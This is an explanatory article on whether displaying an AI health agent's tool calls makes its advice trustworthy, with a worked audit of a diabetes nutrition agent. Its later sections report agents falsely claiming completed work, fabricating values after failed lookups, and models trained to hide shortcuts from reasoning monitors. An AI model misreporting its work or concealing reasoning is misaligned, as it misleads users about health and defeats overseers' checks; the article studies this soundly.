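# Whether showing users the tool calls behind an AI agent's answer makes health advice more trustworthy

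## What an agent's displayed steps are and how trust in advice is measured

An AI health agent is a language model that plans how to answer a health question and calls outside software, such as a food database, a store of readings from the user's watch or a calculator that turns lab results into a risk score. An interface can show the user every request the agent makes to this software, including what it sent and what came back. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used tools such as ChatGPT for health information or advice in the past year.

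Abbasian, Yang and colleagues (2024), who built an agent for people with diabetes, wrote in *Knowledge-Infused LLM-Powered Conversational Health Agent* that showing users an agent's steps makes it more trustworthy and gives them confidence in its responses. These are separate claims, since the display could make users more confident in advice that is no more trustworthy. That could do harm, because people would follow wrong answers more readily.

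### One question, from start to finish

*RubricsTree* (2026), a paper on grading personal health agents, reproduces one agent's run on the question "How do I improve hypertension?" The agent has eight tools, all ordinary Python functions, which either fetch the user's data or calculate something from it. The model compares the question with the list of tools and identifies what information is missing. It then outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and any inputs the tool needs. The tool runs and returns text, which the model reads along with everything else before it continues. The request, inputs and result together make up a tool call. The model can make at most two calls at a time, and it repeats the process if information is still missing.

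For the hypertension question, the agent first fetched the user's profile and lab results, which gave age, weight, activity level, glucose, insulin, HDL cholesterol and triglycerides. It then requested a week of data from the user's wearable device and used a calculator to compute two measures from the lab values: the ratio of triglycerides to HDL and an index of insulin resistance called HOMA-IR. Another calculator gave the body mass index. The agent then fetched minutes of deep, light and REM sleep from the wearable and used a last calculator to convert them to percentages. After these seven calls, it wrote an answer in which it addressed an underlying cause such as insulin resistance and commented favorably on the user's sleep and activity.

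The values in the trace don't include a blood pressure reading, salt intake or current medication. A doctor would probably notice this straight away, but many users would likely see seven successful calls and a calculated index and feel reassured.

Displayed steps are *faithful* when they match what the agent did and what produced the answer. Faithful steps can still lead to bad advice. For example, HOMA-IR multiplies fasting glucose by fasting insulin and divides by a constant. If the user gave blood after breakfast, the calculator would still return a number and the record of the call would be accurate, but the result would be invalid because the inputs weren't fasting values.

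### Four things an interface can show

"Displayed steps" can mean anything an interface shows about how an agent reached its answer, which covers four rather different kinds of information from different sources.

The **execution log** is the record of tool calls kept by the software that runs the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a published standard for connecting models to tools, the model picks the tool, client software sends the request, and a server returns a result or an error. The standard recommends that client software log tool usage for audit and show users the inputs before a call goes out. The stated reason for showing inputs is to prevent data leaks, not to help people judge advice. The model affects what the log contains because it chooses the tools and writes the inputs. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a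 growing history that pairs each model action requesting a tool with the observation the tool returned, so the model writes about half of the entries. But in normal operation the model can't enter a call that never took place or change what the tool returned.

**Narrated steps** are the model's own account of what it did, such as "I looked at your lab results and last week's sleep." The model generates this account the same way it generates any other text, and no mechanism ensures that it matches the log. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a display setting that returns only narrated steps, which are the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls.

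**Reasoning text** is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. For Claude, Anthropic returns only a summary written by a different model, and developers cannot get the original through any setting. Its recent models return no reasoning text by default. When a health app built on such a model shows its reasoning, the summary might not match the original reasoning, and that reasoning might not be what produced the answer.

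**Citations** are links from the answer to documents. Someone outside wrote the document and a search tool found it, but the model usually chooses which of its own sentences cite it. That choice is the least reliable step. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that an answer can carry relevant-looking citations without reflecting what the sources contain.

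On a screen, the log and the model's narration can be hard to tell apart. A line reading "Checked your lab results", with a tick beside it, might come from either. The log deserves more belief, because it would have no such entry if the agent had skipped the lab results, while the narration still might.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Trustworthiness is how far the advice deserves that attitude, because it is correct and its errors can be found. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether a user follows the advice or overrides it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank advisor but still sees the advisor's recommendation as the best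 option available. People also reject particular suggestions from advisors they generally trust.

A rise in trust is not evidence that advice has become more trustworthy. Suppose an agent starts showing its steps in a panel but gives the same answers as before, and its average trust rating rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The share of correct answers hasn't changed. The panel could have made the advice more trustworthy only by helping people find the errors, which the trust questionnaire didn't measure. If the agent was poor and the panel worked well, trust should have fallen.

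Trust isn't a very good guide to behaviour either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In the same experiment, people who used the evidence in their decisions reported lower reliance on the system, while people who used its explanations reported higher reliance. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may simply look at evidence more, but it suggests that showing the steps could raise or lower reported reliance depending on which steps people read.

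In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour objectively and concluded that feelings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew about.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

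Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that scoring it by counting how often people do each mixes up two situations. A user who follows correct advice may have recognised it as correct, or may already have had the same answer, which the AI only confirmed.

Their solution is to make people answer twice. The user commits to an answer, sees the advice, and then answers again. Cases where the user and the AI agreed at the start drop out, and two measures describe what is left:

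Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was right, the AI was wrong and the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong

For example, suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no health questions with an agent's help. On 20 of them, the person starts out wrong and the agent is right. The person switches on 12, so RAIR is 60%. On another 10, the person starts out right and the agent is wrong. The person keeps the correct answer on 4, so RSR is 40%. On the other 6, the person switches from a correct answer to a wrong one, which is the damaging kind of over-reliance (following wrong advice).

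Both numbers are necessary because a user who always follows the agent scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, while a user who always ignores it scores the opposite. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar tradeoff. Explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed the important features, but to a lower RSR than no explanation.

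Single combined scores have the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed the AI did not detectably depend on whether the AI was right. When an AI is right most of the time, anything that makes people follow it more will raise a combined score, whether or not they get better at spotting mistakes.

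The experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues first used their measures also shows that reliance can change while trust stays about the same. About 200 people judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on eight of them. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them, a difference right at the usual threshold of significance, while RSR barely changed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in RAIR.

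These measures fit health advice imperfectly. They require an initial answer from the user, and a person who asks how to improve hypertension usually doesn't have one. They also require someone to know the right answer, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, people looking for health information often can't check what they get, so their real decision may be whether to ask a language model at all. Dropping cases of initial agreement also excludes users whose mistaken beliefs the agent confirms. Raees and Papangelis note that an older scoring method would count these cases as over-reliance, while RAIR and RSR don't count them. This seems like a real gap for health advice, since a false belief could be harder to shift once an agent has endorsed it.

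### How much should sound-looking steps count?

So far this has been about what users do. There is also the question of what they *should* do when an agent's steps look fine, and some basic probability answers it. Let a be the agent's accuracy, s1 the share of its correct answers whose steps look sound, and s0 the share of its wrong answers whose steps look sound. Then, by Bayes' rule:

P(correct | steps look sound) = a·s1 / (a·s1 + (1−a)·s0)

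Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If its steps look sound for 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, then 760 correct answers and 160 wrong ones have steps that look sound. An answer with sound-looking steps therefore has about an 83% chance of being correct (760 out of 920), so seeing those steps justifies about three percentage points more confidence than the 80% a user would start with.

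If wrong answers look sound only 20% of the time, the sound-looking answers include 40 wrong ones instead of 160, and the probability that a sound-looking answer is correct rises to 95%. The agent is no more accurate and its correct answers look no better, so the improvement comes entirely from wrong answers looking sound less often. The value of displaying the steps depends on that difference. When wrong answers look sound as often as correct ones (s0 = s1), even flawless steps should not change the user's confidence.

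With the same numbers and s0 at 80%, 40 correct answers and 40 wrong ones have steps that look unsound, so a user who notices a problem should lower their confidence in the answer from 80% to 50%. Steps that look fine should raise it by only three points. A display like this one therefore gives little reason for reassurance, but it is fairly good at warning users who read it that an answer may be wrong.

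Both s1 and s0 depend on the reader and the kind of display as well as on the agent. The missing blood pressure reading lowers s0 for a doctor, but probably not for a user who wouldn't think to look for it. An execution log can expose a skipped lookup, whereas a model describing its own work can write an equally smooth paragraph whether or not it did the lookup, which would push s0 up towards s1. Counts from the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues give rough estimates of both values. If an answer "looks sound" when most of the physicians rating it thought that at least one citation supported it, s1 is about 85% and s0, the share of wrong answers that looked sound, is about 46%.

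## The diabetes agent behind the claim and what its authors tested

Abbasian and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, built a fairly narrow agent for people with diabetes. A user types in what they ate during the day, and the agent reports whether their carbohydrate, fat, saturated fat, protein, sodium, sugar and fibre intake falls within recommended ranges. The developers worried that a language model relying only on its training could get such details wrong in fluent, persuasive prose, so they had the agent take its figures from a food database and used ordinary software for the arithmetic.

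### How the agent answers a question about meals

The agent runs on openCHA, an open-source framework for building health agents, which Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Conversational Health Agents*. The diabetes paper includes one worked example. A user had a spinach and banana smoothie for breakfast, quinoa salad with grilled vegetables for lunch and beef stir-fry with brown rice for dinner, and asks whether these meals are appropriate for their diabetes.

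The task planner, a language model (GPT-3.5-turbo in this agent), first receives the question and a list of the available tools. It proposes three different sequences of tool calls, lists the pros and cons of each and picks one. In response to a second prompt, it turns the chosen plan into a few lines of Python that make the calls.

The developers wrote two tools for this job. One sends the food description to Nutritionix, a commercial database that accepts plain English and returns nutrient values for common foods at standard portion sizes. The other adds up the day's nutrients, compares the totals with fixed limits and labels each nutrient "Risky" or "Not Risky." The developers chose the limits from medical guidelines and other publications, and the language model does not influence them.

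A program called the task executor runs the Python code. For each tool, the developer chooses whether the result goes back to the model or into a data store. If the result is stored, the planner gets only a key that it can pass to the next tool. Storage is useful for large results, such as a month of readings from a watch.

Finally, a language model called the response generator writes the answer from a prompt that includes a record of the tool calls. Abbasian and colleagues instruct it to treat this record as its "trusted source" and never to go beyond it. This is a sensible defence against made-up facts, but it leaves no part of the agent responsible for checking the tools' results. If the calculator returns a wrong percentage, a response generator that follows its instructions will repeat it.

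### What users get when they ask about the steps

In the discussion section of the diabetes paper, Abbasian and colleagues write that users can ask about the sequence of tasks behind a response, the data sources or how a risk was calculated, and that the agent can then describe the tasks and show their results. They say this transparency "enhances the trustworthiness" of the agent, "fostering user confidence in the responses."

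In the framework paper, Abbasian and colleagues argue more carefully that transparency helps build trust because it lets people evaluate how trustworthy and reliable an agent is. By that reasoning, transparency could also make people trust a bad agent less. The diabetes paper leaves out this possibility and describes transparency as raising trustworthiness directly. In the journal version of the framework paper, also titled *Conversational health agents*, Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues (2025) write only that transparency fosters trust, and they report no test of this with users.

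Users seem to see an account that the model writes from the execution log, rather than the log itself. openCHA keeps a record of previous actions, and when a user types something like "Name the tasks used," the response generator lists them in the chat, with the record in its prompt. This should be more reliable than asking a model to recall what it did without a record. But the published design has no step that compares the reply with the log, and the task names that users see are display names that developers chose. Users also have to think to ask, since the sample answer about the meals doesn't mention Nutritionix or list any tool calls.

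The model also gets an incomplete record, because openCHA leaves a tool's result out of the response generator's prompt when the result goes into the data store. If a developer set up the food lookup this way, the response generator wouldn't receive the foods and portions the database had matched, so it couldn't report them accurately if a user asked.

The example in the journal version is about stress rather than food. An agent takes the pulse signal from a smartwatch, computes 32 measures of heart rate variability and compresses them to 12. A small neural network uses these to assign one of five stress levels. A user who asks about the tasks learns that the agent used the pulse signal and heart rate variability. This is accurate, but it leaves out the network's error rate, which was 14% on test data. For someone deciding how seriously to take a high stress reading, the error rate is probably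 more useful than the list of tasks.

On the UCI Institute for Future Health's project page, *openCHA*, the developers go further, writing that users can "follow the logic behind each given response." But knowing the names of the signals behind a stress score doesn't really let someone follow how 12 compressed numbers became "level 4."

### What the 100-question test measured

Abbasian and colleagues collected 100 questions about people's daily meals. To get reference answers, they looked up the nutritional values by hand, added them up and applied the guidelines, which gave 700 labels (seven nutrients for each of 100 days). They then asked their agent and GPT-4 the same questions. They gave GPT-4 no database and prompted it to estimate the nutrients and compare them with the guidelines.

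| Nutrient | Range labelled "Not Risky" | Agent's agreement with reference | GPT-4's agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | under 45% of energy | 84% | 49% |
| Fat | 20–35% of energy | 94% | 52% |
| Saturated fat | under 10% of energy | 99% | 68% |
| Protein | 15–20% of energy | 90% | 17% |
| Sodium | under 2,300 mg | 95% | 73% |
| Sugars | under 25 g | 91% | 58% |
| Fibre | 20–35 g | 92% | 46% |

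The agent matched the reference on 645 of the 700 labels, and GPT-4 matched it on 363. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4, which had no tools, is several generations old, and the agent used tools with an even older model. Evaluations have also grown a lot since then. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* evaluates a later system using 11 benchmark tasks and more than 7,000 annotations, with 1,350 hours of work from health experts.

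A bigger problem is that the agent's 92% measures how consistently it applied its developers' rule, because the reference labels come from the same limits they built into the tool. If they had set the carbohydrate limit at 40% instead of 45%, both sets of labels would have changed together, and the agent might have scored about the same. The test can reveal a failed food lookup or an addition error, but not whether the rule is good advice for someone with diabetes.

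GPT-4's score of 17% on protein is also odd, because guessing randomly between the two labels would score about 50%. A score that low means its answers differed systematically from the reference. One possible explanation is that 15–20% is a narrow range, most of the sample days fell outside it, and GPT-4 usually answered "Not Risky." If GPT-4 gave that answer every time, then 83 of the 100 days were "Risky" for protein, and a program that always answered "Risky" would have scored 83%, seven points below the agent. The paper doesn't report how many days were risky for each nutrient, so it is hard to know how impressive the agent's scores are.

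None of this tests the claim about transparency. No users took part, and the developers measured neither trust nor whether anyone could spot a wrong answer. They also didn't compare a version of the agent that explains its steps with one that doesn't. The agent beat GPT-4 because it had a database and a calculator, and it would have got the same score if their use had been hidden from users. The UCI Institute for Future Health's project page attributes trustworthiness to the use of sources that experts have verified, and lists explainability separately, further down. The test gives some support only to the point about verified sources.

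### Checking the sample answer by hand

The agent's answer to the question about the smoothie, salad and stir-fry gives an amount for every nutrient, and gives carbohydrate, fat and protein as shares of the day's energy too. A reader can check those shares with the standard conversion of 4 kcal per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 kcal per gram of fat.

| Nutrient | Amount shown | Share of energy shown | Energy by standard conversion | Recalculated share | Day's total energy implied by the share shown |
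|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 121.2 g | 46% | 485 kcal | 45% | about 1,050 kcal |
| Fat | 43.25 g | 37% | 389 kcal | 36% | about 1,050 kcal |
| Protein | 53.01 g | 8% | 212 kcal | 20% | about 2,650 kcal |

The recalculated shares are each energy figure divided by the total of all three, 1,086 kcal. Carbohydrate and fat come out within about one percentage point of what the agent displayed, but protein comes out at 20% instead of 8%. The last column gives the day's total energy implied by each displayed share. For 53 grams of protein to be 8% of the total, the user would have to have eaten about 2,650 kcal, while the carbohydrate and fat shares both imply about 1,050 kcal.

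The small differences for carbohydrate and fat aren't suspicious, because food databases list their own energy totals, which can differ a little from this arithmetic. For instance, fibre provides less energy than other carbohydrate. But differences of this kind are too small to turn 20% into 8%.

A quicker check, which needs no conversion factors, is to add up the displayed shares of energy from carbohydrate, fat and protein. The meals contained no alcohol, so nearly all the energy must have come from these three, and their shares should total about 100%, but they total 91%.

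This error reverses the advice. The recommended range for protein is 15–20%, so a user who reads "8%" will conclude that they need more protein, when they are already at the upper limit. If they added about 22 grams of pure protein to raise the reported 8% to 15%, their actual share would rise to about 26%.

Abbasian and colleagues nonetheless scored the answer as correct on all seven nutrients, including protein, because the reference label for protein was also "Risky." They scored only the labels, not the numbers or reasons given with them. The label may even have been right for a reason the agent didn't give. Protein is 20.1% of energy, just over the limit, if the total is the roughly 1,050 kcal that the other shares imply, but 19.5%, within the range, if the total is 1,086 kcal. The carbohydrate label is just as sensitive to small differences in the calculation, since 46% is over the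 limit and the recalculated 44.6% is under it. The developers noticed this kind of problem and mention a case in which they calculated 44% by hand and the agent calculated 45%.

GPT-4 estimated protein at 20% of energy for the same meals and answered "Not Risky," which the developers marked as wrong. The agent's own gram figures fit GPT-4's 20% much better than they fit the agent's 8%. But GPT-4 didn't do better overall, because it put fat at 25%, which is far too low, and carbohydrate at 50–55%, which is too high.

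It isn't clear where the 8% came from. The calculator may have returned it, in which case the answer faithfully reported a bad calculation. Or the calculator may have returned 20% and the response generator misreported it, making the answer unfaithful. The published answer looks the same either way, and so would a follow-up explanation in the model's own words if it repeated the 8%. Checking the execution log would settle the question, which is a decent argument for giving users the log as well as a model's account of it.

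The example partly supports the developers' claim. The displayed numbers made the answer easier to check, and nobody could have found the mistake if the agent had answered only "Protein: Risky." But this was the one answer the developers chose to print in full, and they marked the protein label as correct, apparently without adding up the shares. This is only one anecdote, but if the people who built the calculator can miss the mistake, a user asking about dinner probably will too.

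Another weakness is that the agent's figures look more exact than they are. The user never said how much they ate, so the amounts are based on the database's standard portions. GPT-4 began its answer by warning that an accurate analysis would need portion sizes and ingredient quantities. The agent gave no such warning and reported sodium as 1572.42 mg. Its total of about 1,050 kcal is roughly half of what many adults eat in a day, so the real portions may well have been larger. If every portion had been 50% larger, the shares of energy would have been the same, but sodium would have been about 2,360 mg and its label would have changed from "Not Risky" to "Risky."

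### Where the recommended ranges come from

A user who asks how the agent calculated the carbohydrate risk could learn that it compared 46% with a recommended limit of 45%. That would accurately describe what the tool did, but Abbasian and colleagues write that there is no overarching recommended range for carbohydrate. They took the 45% from a report that patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes in the US were getting about that share of their energy from carbohydrate. The agent presents this measure of what patients eat as a "Recommended range." If 45% is roughly the average, a large share of patients must be above it, and the agent would label their diets "Risky" even if they were only slightly above it.

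The protein range has a better source but little evidence behind it. The developers set it at 15–20% based on the American Diabetes Association's standards of care, but acknowledge there is no concrete evidence that a particular range helps control blood sugar. The answer uses the same wording for this range as for the sodium limit of 2,300 mg, which the Association recommends for people with type 2 diabetes and which matches the advice for the general population. Users cannot tell that one "Risky" label deserves more attention than another.

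The agent compared the day's total sugar, 33.47 grams, with a limit of 25 grams, which the developers based on American Heart Association guidelines for *added* sugar. Some of the total must have come from the banana in the smoothie. The user might reasonably conclude that they should give up the banana, even though the guideline doesn't cover the sugar naturally found in fruit.

Showing the log wouldn't fix any of this, because the developers chose the limits before the agent ran. The log would contain the input nutrient values, the output labels, and perhaps the number 45, but not the reason for that number. The developers could store a short note on where each limit came from and have the agent display it with the result. "Slightly above the average for US patients with diabetes" is much less alarming than "Risky" and describes the result of the calculation more accurately.

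## Audits of whether displayed steps match what the agent did

Checking the diabetes agent's answer against its execution log would have shown where the 8% for protein came from. In 2026 several research groups did this on a larger scale, comparing what agents wrote about their work with records of their tool calls. Nearly all studied agents that write code or review files. Health agents often do shorter and simpler jobs, so their error rates may be quite different.

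### Tool calls that never happened

Suppose someone uploads 24 old lab reports and asks an agent whether their kidney function is declining. The agent opens only 15 of them but writes, "I went through all 24 reports and your results are stable." If the decline shows up only in the other nine, the user gets false reassurance and has no reason to look further.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim about their work when reviewing files. They gave twelve models five tasks, such as vetting mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service's code, and ran nearly every combination 20 times, for 1,140 runs. All the files for a task fit within what each model could read at once, and nobody had sabotaged the tools. Software checked the tool calls and counted a file as opened if at least one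 line unique to it had reached the model. Another language model compared this count with the agent's final report.

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the unopened files in 213 and disclosed them in 152. So about 80% of its accounts of incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete.

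The agent opened every file in 366 runs, so at most 366 of its 775 claims of a complete review (47%) could have been true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (77%), but their users at least knew that the review was partial.

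The study shows that an agent's own account of whether it finished the work can be unreliable, but the 80% figure doesn't apply directly to health agents. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and an agent that fetches seven small results has much less to skip.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and edit other agents, nine final reports on building or optimizing an agent made claims that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. Agents admitted partial completion or failure in 21 reports, none of which conflicted with the record. In some of the nine unsupported reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. A health agent might similarly write "I double-checked the calculation"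 without calling the calculator again. If this pattern holds for health agents, users should generally believe an agent when it says it couldn't reach their sleep data, but check when it says it looked at everything.

Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues cite the research lab Transluce's 2025 investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported reducing them by rewarding the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

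An agent may also skip the only call it needed. For example, it might tell a user that they got "about 70 minutes" of deep sleep last night without fetching any data. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, report how often models answered directly when they needed a tool. The rate was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 11.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.5% for MiniMax-M2.5, all now fairly old models. When they trained a small open model by rewarding it for choosing the right action, its overall accuracy rose from 69% to 72%, but its rate of false direct answers also rose, from 17% to 25%. Their own training method, which also rewards the model for being less certain about wrong choices, brought that rate down to 5%.

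### Failed lookups and results left out

Sometimes the agent makes the right call but the tool returns nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this situation with 1,024 questions about fictional records in 16 areas, including medical results such as a patient's latest haemoglobin value. The model has to call a tool that always returns something unusable, so the only honest answer is that the lookup failed.

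The main results cover the 688 questions the tool was supposed to be able to answer. The model, gemini-2.5-flash, gave a dishonest answer to 14.1% of them. In all but one of these cases, it invented a value or passed on the unusable one as the answer. In the remaining case, it blamed a restriction that didn't exist. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool labelled its failure as an error. In the table, the percentages come from the experiment and the health examples are hypothetical.

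| What the tool returned | Health example | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| An error or timeout | The lab's system is down | 0% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | A hidden HIV test result | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | Random characters in place of haemoglobin | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated or expired data | Last month's heart rate from a watch that stopped syncing | 18.6% |
| "OK", with the needed field missing | A blood count without haemoglobin | 14.0% |
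| "OK", with no data | An empty medication list | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the response cut off | A report that ends before the result | 3.5% |

Reading missing data as "none", which Sethi and colleagues counted as fabrication, may be the most dangerous of these behaviours for a health agent, even though its rate is fairly low. An agent that read an empty medication list this way could tell someone on a blood thinner that they take no medication, and then recommend a painkiller that increases bleeding. Users also got almost no warning about doubtful values. Only one response in 5,111 gave a value and said it might be unreliable.

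The diabetes agent's instruction to treat the record of tool calls as its "trusted source" could make this worse. Sethi's team used a similar instruction to base answers on the value the tool returned. The dishonesty rate was 14.1% with the instruction and 10.2% without it. Three other models also fabricated more often with the instruction, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. An instruction meant to prevent fabrication may therefore encourage it when a tool fails silently.

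Sethi and colleagues reduced the dishonesty rate to 0.87% with a simple fix, an added instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer. The model writes this line, so it is a narrated step, but it was a very reliable warning. At least 99.7% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports of failure. An app could read the line automatically and tell the user that the lookup had failed. The evidence is limited because the main model is old and smaller models had higher dishonesty rates. The researchers also invented the failures, so the experiment can't show how often real lab systems return bad data.

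An agent could also fetch a result successfully but leave it out of its answer. In the file reviews, the agent left a planted defect out of its report 17% of the time even when every line needed to identify it had reached the model. A health agent could likewise fetch a dangerously high potassium value and not mention it, and the progress line "Checked your lab results" would still be accurate.

### Conclusions broader than the results

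An agent might send only two of a user's three medicines to an interaction checker, get back a result of no interactions, and write, "Your medicines are safe to take together." The agent made the call and the checker worked, but the result covers only one of the three possible pairs.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents real cases in which agents claimed broader outcomes than their work supported. In one case, a coding agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client instead of the real one. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A faithful report would have described only the startup with the mock client. For the medicines, the equivalent would be "I found no interaction between these two; I didn't check the third."

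It is harder to say how common this is. In one part of *AgentSWE*, coding agents modified other agents, and researchers compared the modified agents' claims about their work with logs of their effects and the files they produced. This evidence contradicted at least one claim in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent. Each run included several test cases, and one contradiction was enough to count the run, so the rate per answer must be lower than 39%.

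These checks need more than a list of completed actions. *AgentSWE* notes that an entry marked "completed" doesn't prove that the system reached the intended state. For example, a health agent's log could show that it requested a medication reminder even though the phone's notifications were off.

### Reasoning text that leaves out the cause

A tired user writes, "I'm pretty sure it's my thyroid." The agent's reasoning text lists fatigue, weight gain and a borderline thyroid test, and concludes that the thyroid is the likely cause. If the agent would have suggested low iron without the user's remark, then the remark changed the answer and the reasoning text left it out. A reader could discover this only by asking the question again without the remark and seeing whether the answer changed. Smyth and colleagues cite research going back to 2023 on explanations that omit what drove a model's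 answer.

Google recently found that training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety documentation, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

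In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. But a health company that trained its model to write reasoning that patients find reassuring might get the same result, because the easiest way for the model to remove worrying text is to stop mentioning the problem.

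Reasoning text may also become less useful as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes.

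Reasoning text can still be informative when it is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost 64% of its shortcuts.

Suppose an agent takes a shortcut on 100 of its 1,000 answers and mentions the shortcut in its reasoning text for 64 of them. If a reader catches and rejects those 64, 36 of the remaining 936 answers rest on a shortcut, so the share falls from 10% to just under 4%. This helps, but reasoning text that mentions no shortcut still doesn't prove that an answer is sound. The reader also needs the original text, since a summary like the one Anthropic provides might leave out the sentence that mentions the shortcut.

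### Right answers from wrong calls

An agent could look up the wrong dish, get 1,900 mg of sodium instead of 1,600 mg, and still correctly label the day "Not Risky" because both figures are under the 2,300 mg limit. The same mistake might push the next day's total over the limit. A test that scores only labels would miss the first day's mistake, as happened with the diabetes agent's protein label.

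How often agents reach correct answers through wrong tool calls probably depends on how easy the answer is to guess. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported only 1.8% of the planted defects when they hadn't read all the evidence, because a specific defect is hard to guess. A health label with two options is much easier to guess. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens with health agents, which is a fairly important gap.

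The closest medical work scores written reasoning. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, argue that reasoning built on fabricated evidence is dangerous even when the final answer is correct. They had a model write its observations, evidence, two to five reasoning steps and a conclusion for questions from three medical datasets. Another model scored this text for coherence, evidence support, hallucination, completeness and whether the conclusion followed from the steps. The researchers also inserted faults, such as changed numbers and swapped steps, to see how much each lowered the scores. Three clinicians rated examples from one dataset, and their ratings generally agreed with the automated scores.

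They found that only 15.3% of the reasoning steps carried most of the information about quality, so a user who skims a list of steps could easily miss the important ones.

But this method can't establish whether an agent's steps are faithful, because it doesn't compare the text with a log of the agent's actions. If a model invented a plausible potassium value and reasoned well from it, the evaluator might not be able to tell. The overall score also depends partly on matching the reference answer, so a lucky answer makes the reasoning behind it look better.

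Shao and colleagues trained agents to investigate patients' MRI scans. They recorded 147,434 runs by a larger model and used an AI judge to select good examples for training. The judge received only text, so it scored the stated argument without checking whether the findings were visible in the scans. It didn't require a correct answer either, and about 95% of the recordings passed. In later training, their small model learned the surface form of an explanation before it could reliably settle on an answer, which is a good reason not to treat professional-sounding steps as a sign of competence.

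### What a log can settle and what links would add

A user can tell from a log whether a call happened, what the agent sent and what came back. If the agent claims to have read 24 lab reports and the log shows 15, the user can see the problem without medical knowledge. The user can also spot a redacted or empty result if the interface shows the returned value. An interface that shows only a green tick could hide such a result, because the tool still reported "OK."

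Conclusions that go too far are harder to catch. The log would show that the agent sent two medicines to the checker, but the user would have to compare that with the answer and remember the third medicine. Users can spot a wrong tool call only if they know what the right one would have been. And a log can't show that the user's remark about their thyroid changed the answer, because that happened inside the model without a tool call.

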